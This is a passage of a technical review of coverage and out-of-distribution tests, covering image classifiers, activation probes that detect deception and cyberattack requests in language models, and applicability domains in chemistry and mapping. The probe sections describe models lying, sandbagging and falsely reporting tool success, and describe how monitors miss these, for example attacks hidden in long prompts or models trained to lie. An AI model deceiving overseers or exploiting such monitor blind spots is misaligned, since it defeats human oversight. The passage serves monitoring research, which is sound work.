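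A Mahalanobis test has a better chance of flagging ducks on land, because it accounts for how the two features vary together. They usually agree, so the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and only 0.1 across it. A duck on land has a squared distance of 20, compared with about 1.1 for a duck on water, so a threshold between the two would flag every duck in the park. But mismatched birds make up 5% of the training photographs and all have the same squared distance, so a threshold that accepts even slightly more than 95% of ordinary inputs must accept every mismatched bird.

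This chance depends on the network recording the bird's shape clearly. Training does little to encourage that if the network already gets most answers right from the background. Suppose the second feature is only 0.1 or −0.1, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared distance is then about 2.1 for a duck on land and 2.0 for a duck on water, so no threshold separates them. The duck on land has almost the same features as a landbird on land, so the head gives it the same label.

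It is also easy to construct an input that the tests flag but the head classifies correctly. Suppose the first feature grows with the amount of water in the picture and reaches 5 for a duck far out at sea. The head's score is then 11, which is correct by a wide margin. The squared distance is about 89, so the Mahalanobis test flags the photograph, and the box test flags it too.

Many real images are like the duck at sea. A CLIP model trained only on photographs still classified 18% of renditions correctly. Other examples are the CIFAR-10 test images that Yousefzadeh found outside the training set's convex hull. Small amounts of noise don't explain why they fall outside it, because moving an image to the nearest point of the hull in pixel space visibly changed the object in it.

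To discover that the bird classifier relies on the background, a tester needs labelled photographs in which the background doesn't match the bird, and enough of them to measure accuracy on that group separately. Neither the overall accuracy of 95% nor a high rate of accepted inputs reveals the problem. Probes trained on a language model's activations can fail in the same way when a topic or writing style is correlated with the label in the training data.

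## Experiments on language-model probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token at each of its layers. These lists, called activations, correspond to the feature vectors of an image classifier. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations while the language model stays unchanged. The simplest kind is a linear head that computes a single score and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

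### Why developers use probes

Developers use probes to detect text that calls for intervention, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer in which the model is lying. They use probes mainly because they cost little, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes the cyberattack probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models. Having a second language model of similar size read every conversation could double the cost, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. The paper's best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

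Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect, and real examples are scarce. Researchers usually obtain lies by giving a model a role that rewards lying, or by collecting false statements written by people or other models. In deployment, the model writes its own answers in unscripted conversations and may mislead for other reasons. The probe therefore nearly always classifies text that differs from its training data.

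### A probe that failed inside the covered subspace

This difference could make a probe fail in two ways. The new text may depend on directions in activation space that the training text never used, which a coverage test could detect. Or the training text may have used all the necessary directions, but the probe may have given them the wrong weights. Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran an experiment that distinguishes these two cases in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*.

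Yoo and Skapars trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The source dataset, Roleplaying, puts the model in simple scenarios with an opportunity to lie. The three target datasets were Insider Trading Report, Insider Trading Confirm and Sandbagging. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this and has to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each response, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones. That left 231 source responses, of which 172 were deceptive, and 255, 122 and 621 responses in the three targets, respectively.

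The procedure had four steps:

1. Run each response through the model and average the activations at layer 15 over the response's tokens.
2. Rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 on the source data, and apply the same rescaling to the targets.
3. Fit principal components to the source activations and keep the first 100.
4. Train one probe on the full source activations. For comparison, train a probe on each target's own labels, using only the 100 source components, and test it on held-out target responses.

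The AUROCs, here for separating deceptive responses from honest ones, were:

| Target | Trained on source | Trained on target, within the 100 source components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The components fitted to role-play data therefore held enough information to detect deception in all three targets. The source-trained probe could use those components but still learned a direction that transferred poorly. The linear error bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training supplies exact scores. Many rules fit the yes/no labels for 231 responses, and some of them rely on wording that accompanies lies only in role-play.

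Yoo and Skapars did not run a coverage test or report how much of each target activation lay outside the 100 components. A residual test might have flagged many of the target responses. But projecting the targets onto the covered subspace before applying the probe would have helped little, because the probe was already making errors within that subspace.

### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars next asked whether any probe trained only on source labels could do better. They searched greedily for a good subset of the 100 components. Starting from an empty set, they tried adding each component in turn, trained a probe on the source data with each resulting set, and kept the component that most improved the AUROC on the target. They stopped when no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001.

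The search selected an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. Source-trained probes restricted to these components scored about 0.93 on Insider Trading Report and about 0.83 on Sandbagging, close to the target-trained probes. The source data therefore contained a rule that works on each target once the misleading directions are removed. However, choosing the components requires labelled target responses, and a developer with enough of those could train on them directly.

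None of the obvious shortcuts for choosing components worked reliably. Taking the same number of highest-variance components matched the greedy choice only on Insider Trading Confirm, the easy case. Taking the components that the source probe weighted most heavily did about as well as using all of them. Even when components were ranked by the weights of a target-trained probe, a source-trained probe using the top-ranked ones did worse than chance on Sandbagging.

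In the published lists, only five of the greedy search's 35 selections across the three targets are among the first 20 components, and only two are among the 15 that the source probe weighted most. A coverage test that kept 20 components would have put most of the useful directions in its residual. It would also have classified the directions that the source probe relied on too much as familiar.

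Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without target data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight source examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and a 3 to one that mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of project status. No component received a rating above 6, and 19 received a 6 in each of two runs.

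A source-trained probe on those 19 components scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy one. On Sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The original probe left little room for improvement on Insider Trading Confirm.

The first of these gains is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment covers only one model, one layer and one small source dataset. Yoo and Skapars took the layer from earlier work, where it had transferred best between domains. They didn't alter the chosen directions inside the model to check whether those directions carry the contrasts the judge described.

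### A relevant direction outside the span

In Yoo and Skapars's experiment, the probe used the necessary directions incorrectly even though they were covered. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports a case where a direction that influences the model is poorly covered, but the probe can work without it.

Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, questions it often couldn't answer. The model sometimes refused and sometimes invented an answer. A probe predicted which would happen with an AUROC of 0.944 over 549 questions, using 16 principal components of the activation just before the first word of the response. Kazei also examined a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large dictionary of separate directions. Other researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text. Pushing the model's activations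 far enough along this direction made the model begin a refusal on all 30 of the wrongly answered questions tested.

The refusal direction has a cosine of 0.37 with its projection onto the probe's 16-component subspace and 0.79 with its projection onto the span of all 549 benchmark activations. The subspace therefore retains about 14% of the direction's squared length, and the span retains about 62%. For a random direction in the 2,048-dimensional activation space, these shares would average about 1% and 27%. The benchmark covers the refusal direction better than a random one, but more than a third of the refusal direction's squared length lies outside the span of the benchmark's activations.

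Mixing the direction into the probe did not raise the AUROC. The part of the direction outside the full span could not have raised it, because weight there can't change any score in the benchmark. The result is informative about the part inside the span but outside the 16 components, which could have helped but didn't. We can't tell from the 549 questions whether the part outside the span matters for other kinds of question.

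A related mistake is to infer from an accurate probe that the network represents a property along its main directions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that this inference fails even for an untrained network. They fed two hidden coordinates through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 features, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly, because a linear probe can approximate nearly any smooth function of the input if it has enough random features.

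They propose three stricter tests:

- **Reverse prediction:** how much of the features' variance the property explains, instead of how well the features predict the property.
- **Spectral concentration:** whether the leading principal components are themselves linear functions of the property.
- **Transfer:** whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one style of drawing, works under another.

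In the simulation, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the wide random networks, compared with 99% in a trained network with strong weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Six pretrained vision models fell between these values. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, but the first two tests are relevant to coverage. If a property explains little of the variance, a probe may read it from directions that a principal-component test discards, and high accuracy on the training distribution won't reveal this.

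### Matching the detector's data to the task

Practical studies of lie detectors suggest that the choice of training data matters more than model size. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to help train language models. Developers often train a model on judgements of which of two answers is better, and a hurried reviewer may prefer a plausible lie. In their method, answers that the probe flags as suspicious go to an expensive, more reliable reviewer, and a cheap one judges the rest. The experiments simulated both reviewers.

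When the detector's threshold was set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, 34% of the trained model's responses were deceptive and undetected for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The probes performed well at every model size, with AUROCs above 0.98. Part of the drop occurred because the larger models were already less deceptive before the final stage of training.

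Those detectors were trained on the same dataset as the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets: MASK, in which a model is under pressure to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, which consists of simple true and false statements. At a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive answers, the detector trained on the task's dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. On Llama, the MASK detector flagged 3.7% and the TrueFalseFacts detector 14%. On Qwen, MASK detectors flagged between 43% and 67%.

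The transferred detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the matched one did, but the mismatch caused more false alarms. A detector that flags half of all honest answers doesn't save the expensive reviewer much work. Setting the detection rate at 90% on the new data also requires labelled examples of that data. A developer without them would have to keep the old threshold without knowing either error rate.

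The source of the text mattered as well as its subject. When a detector trained on answers written by people or other models was applied to the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely prevented this. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a detector's training data must cover the distribution used in fine-tuning, the later training that the detector supervises. They use "cover" to refer to the kinds of text in the data, and did not measure coverage with a test on activations.

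False-alarm guarantees also require new text to come from the same distribution as the text used to set the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives one that holds for any probe score. If a developer scores 999 harmless texts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, a new harmless text from the same distribution will exceed it at most 1% of the time on average. The guarantee does not limit how often other kinds of harmless text set off the alarm.

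A more powerful classifier trained on more kinds of lie can still fail to generalize to new kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 language models as lie detectors instead of fitting a probe to fixed activations. They used lies from 12 settings, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help.

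The detectors transferred between similar settings. One trained on examples of a model denying it could produce ASCII drawings also worked on a model that deliberately played chess badly, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The labels may explain some of this gap. About a quarter of them changed when a second language model reviewed them, because it is often unclear whether a model is lying or confused.

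Models trained to deceive are a harder case still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four lie detectors on models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, all four worked better on more capable models. But the two detectors that were activation probes became much less accurate on models trained to lie. Training can therefore change how a model's activations relate to honesty, even if the probe and the subject of conversation stay the same.

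### Short attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues found an equally severe failure in probes for requests for help with cyberattacks. This target is clearer than lying, whose vagueness might explain the failures on lies. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which they hid an attack request among whole code repositories. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

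The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average. If 50 tokens of an attack score 4 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1, the average is −1 to three decimal places, and the attack disappears. Taking the highest score instead would find it, but the highest of a million scores can also be large by accident. A compromise is to average within a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest window. These are some of the results:

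| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues got nearly the same result from the windowed probe without any long training prompts. The shift to long prompts could therefore be handled either by covering the deployment distribution in training or by choosing a probe design suited to the shift. The windowed probe still did poorly on a different shift, missing 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

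A coverage test on the averaged activation would probably miss the long attacks too, because their average is close to that of ordinary code and the training data included harmless coding requests. Checking prompt length would have flagged all the long attacks. But as with the drawings removed from CLIP's training data, it is hard to know in advance which property to measure.

### Probes that did transfer

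McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, obtained much better transfer. Their probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using only messages that GPT-4o had written, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, tool use and hostile prompts in several languages. The average AUROC was above 0.91.

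The way McKenzie and colleagues built the training data probably helped. GPT-4o's first attempts signalled high stakes with a few stock words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations first, then write messages with different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a classifier could sort by telltale words alone. High stakes may also be easier to detect than lying, because whether a message concerns someone's health is visible in the text, whereas a lie and an honest answer can be worded identically.

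The evaluation somewhat favoured the probes, because the tests left out ambiguous messages and GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, although human checks mostly agreed with its labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes messages, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one message in 100 were high-stakes, the probe would produce 43 correct flags and 99 false ones per 10,000 messages.

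The filtering also left in some telltale words. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled messages from the deployment setting improved the probes significantly. A developer who can get that many labels may benefit more from them than from any test that runs without labels.

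Transfer also depends on the language model. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question would be correct, then applied them to other question sets without retraining. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. On similarly small Qwen and Gemma models, the advantage collapsed. Kazei suggests Llama 3's training as an explanation, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Transfer was also better on Llama than on Qwen in the lie-detector experiments.

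### Flagging unfamiliar text

Anthropic tried a coverage test on a language model's requests early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes measuring how far a new request's activations lay from those of ordinary, helpful requests. The aim was to reject harmful requests without having seen any. The score was a difference between two distances:

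score = squared Mahalanobis distance − the same distance computed as if the features were uncorrelated

The score is high when features combine in an unusual way. For example, if two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an input at (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20, or 2 if the correlation is ignored, and its score is the difference, 18. An input at (3, 3) has squared distances of about 9.5 and 18, so it scores −8.5 and looks more familiar than the mean, which scores 0. The score separated harmful requests from helpful ones better in larger models, and the middle layers of the large models worked best. According to the paper, performance on harmful requests in particular was clearly lower, a tradeoff for a test that could also catch strange or off-topic requests.

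More recent work uses coverage tests to monitor other behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance of activations from those of a trusted dataset, and one variant uses only the top principal components. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds a coverage test to a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. The system flags a text as out-of-distribution if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class mean is too large, whichever label it received.

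Coverage tests withhold judgement for a different reason than most probe systems do. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues pass a text to a larger language model when the probe's score is neither high nor low. In the Gemini experiments, doing this for 8% of texts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the larger model alone. This helps only if the probe gives intermediate scores when it is wrong, and an averaging probe can confidently score a long attack as if it were plain code. A coverage test could catch some of these confident errors, but not those that occur because the probe gives familiar directions the wrong weights.

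Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured the benefit of combining a classifier with tests for unfamiliar inputs. They trained guard models, language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations. The training data excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme sycophancy and deception about the use of software tools. They then added a Mahalanobis test on the activations and a test of perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. The combined monitor raises an alarm if the guard model classifies a conversation as unsafe or a test flags it as unfamiliar.

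In one example, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeded and occurred in a safe conversation. In the test conversation, a call fails and the assistant tells the user it succeeded. The guard model classifies this conversation as safe because it has learned that tool calls are safe, but the coverage test flags the unfamiliar error message.

The combined monitor raised the average share caught across the seven failures from 39% to 45%, with thresholds set to flag few ordinary safe conversations. This gain was larger than the one Feng and colleagues got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures.

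The tests also flag safe conversations that are merely unusual. To measure this, Feng and colleagues included safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They suggest that developers add such conversations to the training data so that the tests stop flagging them. Doing so widens the region that the tests accept, so they might also accept a harmful conversation in Swahili, leaving only the guard model to catch it.

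## Practice in chemistry, ecology and safety engineering

Factories used coverage tests decades before anyone ran them on neural networks, and chemists and mapmakers now use them routinely. Most of these tests use measurements chosen by people, such as a molecule's weight or a hillside's slope, instead of features learned by a network. Many of the models are regressions, which predict a number instead of a class, so their error is the distance from the correct value.

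### Control charts

A chemical plant may record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Engineers fit principal components to readings from a period of normal running, then chart T² and the squared residual length for each new set of readings. If either value exceeds its control limit, someone looks for the cause. Harold Hotelling introduced T² in 1931, and Jackson and Mudholkar published a control limit for the residual in 1979.

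The T² and residual charts pick up different faults. Suppose pressure and flow in a pipe normally rise and fall together. An unusually busy day raises both, which shows up in T². A leak raises the flow and lowers the pressure, which shows up in the residual. A point below both limits means only that the plant is running much as it did in the reference period, so the factory still has to check its product.

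Control charts can also monitor a classifier's inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a system that plots the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity of incoming images on these charts to alert users when the images start to change.

### The applicability domain

Chemists can test whether a compound is toxic or predict it from the compound's structure. They usually make the prediction with a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR). Its inputs are descriptors, which are numerical properties of the molecule, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. Some QSARs predict a number and others a class.

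In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for using QSARs in regulation. One is that every model should have a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which it predicts with a given reliability. OECD guidance (2007) gives the example of a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If the training chemicals are ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol is inside the domain, while methanol (too light) and octanol (too heavy) are outside it.

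With several descriptors, the boundary can be a box, a convex hull, a distance from the training mean or a region of high density. A common choice is a cut-off on leverage:

warning leverage = 3p/n

Here *n* is the number of training chemicals and *p* is the number of descriptors plus one. The average leverage of the training chemicals is *p*/*n*, so the cut-off is three times the average. In one of the OECD's examples, a model trained on 86 chemicals predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, from a single descriptor. The cut-off is 6/86, or about 0.07, and a chemical's leverage exceeds it if its descriptor is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the training mean. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed the cut-off.

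The OECD suggests replacing the descriptors with their principal components before drawing a box, so that the box accounts for correlations. One of the domains in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* accepts a chemical if each of its first two principal components is within three standard deviations of the training mean. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a free software library, offers 11 domain checks, including a principal-component box, leverage and Hotelling's T².

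### Why a covered molecule can still surprise

The OECD's guidance warns against assuming that every prediction inside the domain is reliable, mainly because a chemical may act by a mechanism that the model doesn't capture. For example, simple esters act as narcotics on aquatic animals, but an ester with a halogen atom next to its carbonyl group reacts with large biological molecules and is far more toxic. A leverage test on fat solubility could place this molecule inside the domain, because fat solubility doesn't necessarily reflect this reactivity.

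A prediction for a covered chemical can also be wrong if the body converts that chemical into a different one, because the model predicts the effect of the original. Two of the dihydroxybenzenes, for example, are more toxic than expected because metabolism converts them into highly reactive quinones.

Whether two chemicals belong in the same domain depends on what the model predicts. Phenols and anilines are different chemical classes, but a single model can predict the aquatic toxicity of both because they act in the same way. The same grouping would fail for a model that predicts mutations, because aromatic amines, which include anilines, often cause mutations and phenols don't.

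Some studies are less cautious than the OECD. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* takes leverage below the cut-off to mean that the model can predict a compound's activity reliably. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found no explicit domain for 32 of the thyroid-disruption models it reviewed, or about 37%.

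The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) has regulators assess domain membership and reliability separately. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, they should disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as an experiment being technically impossible. For a substance inside the domain, they still check how well the model performs overall and on similar substances, and whether the prediction fits what chemists know about the mechanism.

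The framework also warns about predictions of no effect. Some models search for molecular fragments known to cause harm. If such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless or may contain a harmful fragment that the model never learned. For regulators, then, a molecule's membership in the model's domain allows the prediction to be assessed but doesn't settle whether to believe it.

### Errors inside and outside the domain

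*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) tested several ways of defining the domain on two regression models. Both models predict the logarithm of a chemical's bioconcentration factor, a measure of how strongly the chemical builds up in living things. Their typical error was about 0.6 on the log scale, or a factor of about four.

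The models had five descriptors and 378 training chemicals. One test set held 95 chemicals, chosen at random from the same collection as the training set, and the other held 108 from a different collection. For each domain, the researchers subtracted the root-mean-square error inside it from the error outside it. A positive difference means that the flagged chemicals had larger errors, as they should. The number of flagged chemicals is in brackets:

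| Domain | First model, same collection | First model, other collection | Second model, same collection | Second model, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-component box | 0.37 (2) | 1.53 (3) | None flagged | 0.02 (2) |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.17 (6) | 0.16 (5) | −0.33 (5) | −0.28 (6) |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.03 (7) | 0.94 (11) | 0.53 (2) | 0.31 (8) |
| Convex hull | −0.05 (22) | 0.37 (31) | 0.05 (16) | 0.05 (21) |
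| Density | 0.16 (29) | 0.37 (46) | 0.06 (28) | 0.46 (47) |

Mahalanobis distance did badly, as the chemicals it flagged had smaller errors than those it accepted in three of four comparisons. The density test flags chemicals in sparsely filled parts of descriptor space. The chemicals it flagged had larger errors than those it accepted in every comparison, but it rejected between 30% and 44% of the chemicals.

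The largest differences rest on very few chemicals. The figure of 1.53 comes from three, and Sahigara and colleagues note that three badly underestimated chemicals account for much of the improvement on that test set. (The table leaves out two other nearest-neighbour scores, because their published differences for the first model are too large to fit the accuracy figures printed beside them.)

For classifiers, the evidence favours confidence scores over coverage scores. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on ten chemical datasets with six kinds of classifier. The coverage scores measured distance or similarity to the nearest training molecules, and the confidence scores used the classifier's own output. The coverage scores never did better than the confidence scores.

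They used each score to rank molecules from those most reliably in one class to those most reliably in the other, and judged the ranking by its AUROC. For random forests predicting whether a compound causes mutations, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.87 and the best coverage score 0.81. Because the ranking also uses the predicted class, even a useless score can have a high AUROC, so they compared each score with random orderings. With random forests, the best confidence scores beat chance on all ten datasets and the best coverage score on five.

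This comparison probably understates what coverage tests can do. The test molecules were mostly random samples from the same datasets as the training molecules, so few of them would have been unfamiliar. A domain check matters most when a chemist moves to a new family of compounds.

*ToxLens* (2026) reports the accuracy of a set of toxicity classifiers on test molecules sorted into four groups by their similarity to the nearest training molecule. Similarity is measured as the proportion of substructures the two molecules share. The mean AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar. For one target, a part of the oestrogen receptor, it rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but for mutations it hardly changed. The paper therefore describes the pattern as an average over all predictions, not a rule for judging single molecules.

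### A domain built on learned features

*Odor-Sight*, a neural network that predicts whether a molecule has an odour, is closer to the image classifiers because its domain uses learned features. On 420 held-out molecules, the results were:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 380 | 40 |
| Classified wrongly | 35 | 6 |
| Error rate | 9.2% | 15.0% |

The error rate was 1.63 times as high outside the domain as inside it, but this is weak evidence. The 40 molecules flagged as outside the domain included six of the 41 errors, and 40 molecules chosen at random would include six or more about 18% of the time. The other 34 flagged molecules were classified correctly, and the test missed 85% of the errors.

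The continuous score, taken from the network's third layer, detected errors better than the yes/no domain, with an AUROC of 0.738. The same signal had an AUROC of 0.51 at the final layer, after the network had pooled its atom-by-atom features into one vector for the whole molecule. A tester who used only the last layer, as most image methods do, would have concluded that the features did not help detect errors.

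The domain also does not match chemists' usual idea of similarity. The cancer drug imatinib, taken as a whole, looks nothing like the training molecules, but it falls inside the domain because the surroundings of its individual atoms are similar to those in the training molecules.

Domain checks also affect which molecules people pursue. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes a computer search for new fragrance molecules. The search generated 18,992 candidates that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to have an odour, but 31.5% of them were outside the classifier's domain. Coverage fell steadily as molecules became more novel, so a filter that keeps only covered candidates tends to discard the most novel ones.

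The domain also did not exclude hazardous candidates. Of the compounds that a separate screen identified as chemically reactive, 81.1% were inside the domain. The classifier may well have been right that these compounds smell, but being inside the domain did not indicate whether they were safe to inhale.

### The area of applicability in mapping

Ecologists often map a quantity, such as soil carbon or the number of plant species, from measurements at a limited number of sites. They fit a model, usually a regression, that predicts the quantity from variables available everywhere, such as rainfall and elevation, and use it to fill in the rest of the map. The measured sites may all be near roads or in a few well-funded countries, so the map can include climates and landscapes that are absent from the training data.

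Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the part of the map where the model's error estimate still holds. They call it the area of applicability, and they define it with a dissimilarity index:

1. Put all the predictors on the same scale, and multiply each by its importance in the model.
2. For each place on the map, find the distance to the nearest training site in this weighted predictor space.
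3. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training sites.

If the training sites are 4 units apart on average and a place is 1 unit from the nearest one, its index is 0.25.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the mapmaker divides the training sites into groups, leaves out one group at a time and measures the model's error on it. Each site gets an index of how much it differs from the most similar site in another group. The threshold is the largest index, ignoring outliers. Cross-validation has tested the model on sites with indices up to about the threshold, so the mapmaker has some reason to expect a similar error at places below it.

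The choice of cross-validation groups affects both the size of the covered area and the error that the mapmaker reports. If the groups are whole regions instead of random selections of sites, each left-out site is further from its nearest neighbour in the other groups. This raises the threshold and enlarges the covered area, but the measured error usually rises too.

Weighting predictors by importance solves part of the problem of irrelevant directions, because a difference in a predictor the model doesn't use adds nothing to the index. But a place with unusual soil acidity can still have a low index if the model hasn't learned acidity's effect on plants.

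Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated landscapes, where they knew the correct value everywhere. Errors inside the area of applicability were comparable to the cross-validation error, which didn't apply outside it. The cross-validation error therefore indicates only the average error to expect inside the area. If the model is poor at its own training sites, a place well inside the area can still have a poor prediction.

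### Boxes around a network's features

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling applied the box test to neural networks in *Outside the Box* (2020). Their monitor groups each class's training features into clusters and draws a box around every cluster. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor raises a warning if the input's features fall outside all the boxes for the predicted class.

Several boxes leave out much of the empty space that a single box would cover. If a class has one cluster near (0, 0) and another near (10, 10), a single box accepts an input at (0, 10), which resembles neither cluster, while two small boxes would flag it. The check is also fast because it needs only two comparisons per feature for each box, and this speed matters on a vehicle with a small computer.

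Later monitors use more information. *Into the Unknown* (2021), by Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, describes a monitor that sends flagged inputs to a person for labelling and adapts both itself and the network as new classes appear. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem build some boxes around training inputs that the network misclassified and others around those it classified correctly. These boxes provide some direct evidence about correctness, which most coverage tests lack. These monitors can warn about suspect inputs, but they don't certify the inputs they accept.

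### Operating conditions and learned features

Safety engineers also use "coverage" to refer to operating conditions rather than a network's features. Before building a self-driving car, they write down the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as the heaviest rain and the strongest wind. These conditions are called the operational design domain, and the case for the car's safety applies only within them.

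Testers then need to show that they have tried enough of those conditions. Yoav, who writes the technology blog of Foretellix, a maker of verification software for self-driving vehicles, describes dividing the domain by properties such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other road users. Testers record how often they have tried each combination and how often the vehicle failed. Trying every combination is impractical, because even ten properties with five values each give almost ten million combinations. The same properties give only 1,125 pairs of values, so testers start with single values or pairs and vary the other properties at random.

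Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for European roads to explain how the written domain can differ from the learned region. A Chinese sign is outside the written domain, so a list of operating conditions can exclude it. The network may also fail to learn some European signs, either because they are rare and appear in few training images, or because of how its developers trained it, even with adequate data. The list can't exclude these signs because they are inside the written domain.

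A feature test might catch any of the three signs, or none. The Chinese sign's features could fall among those of a European sign, like the dog's among the cats', and the test would then miss it. A check on the car's location would catch it immediately.

The feature test can also flag conditions that no engineer would think to list. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Many networks become highly uncertain in a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. A list of conditions would probably not mention ceilings, so the robot would still be within its written domain even though it had left the one it learned.

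Official guidance starts with a written definition of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine-learning systems to define this operational design domain and monitor whether inputs stay within its range and distribution. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for testing to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. A coverage test can help with monitoring inputs or reducing unknown hazards, but it can't replace the written definition, because the network's features may not correspond to any condition that a regulator or driver would recognise.

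### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe several roles for OOD detection in a safety case. During development, it can reveal gaps in the training data and serve as one criterion for release. In operation, a flagged input can trigger an alert to a human operator or switch the vehicle to a simpler, safer mode. Repeated flags can show that the operating environment has changed and engineers need to retrain the network and revise the safety case.

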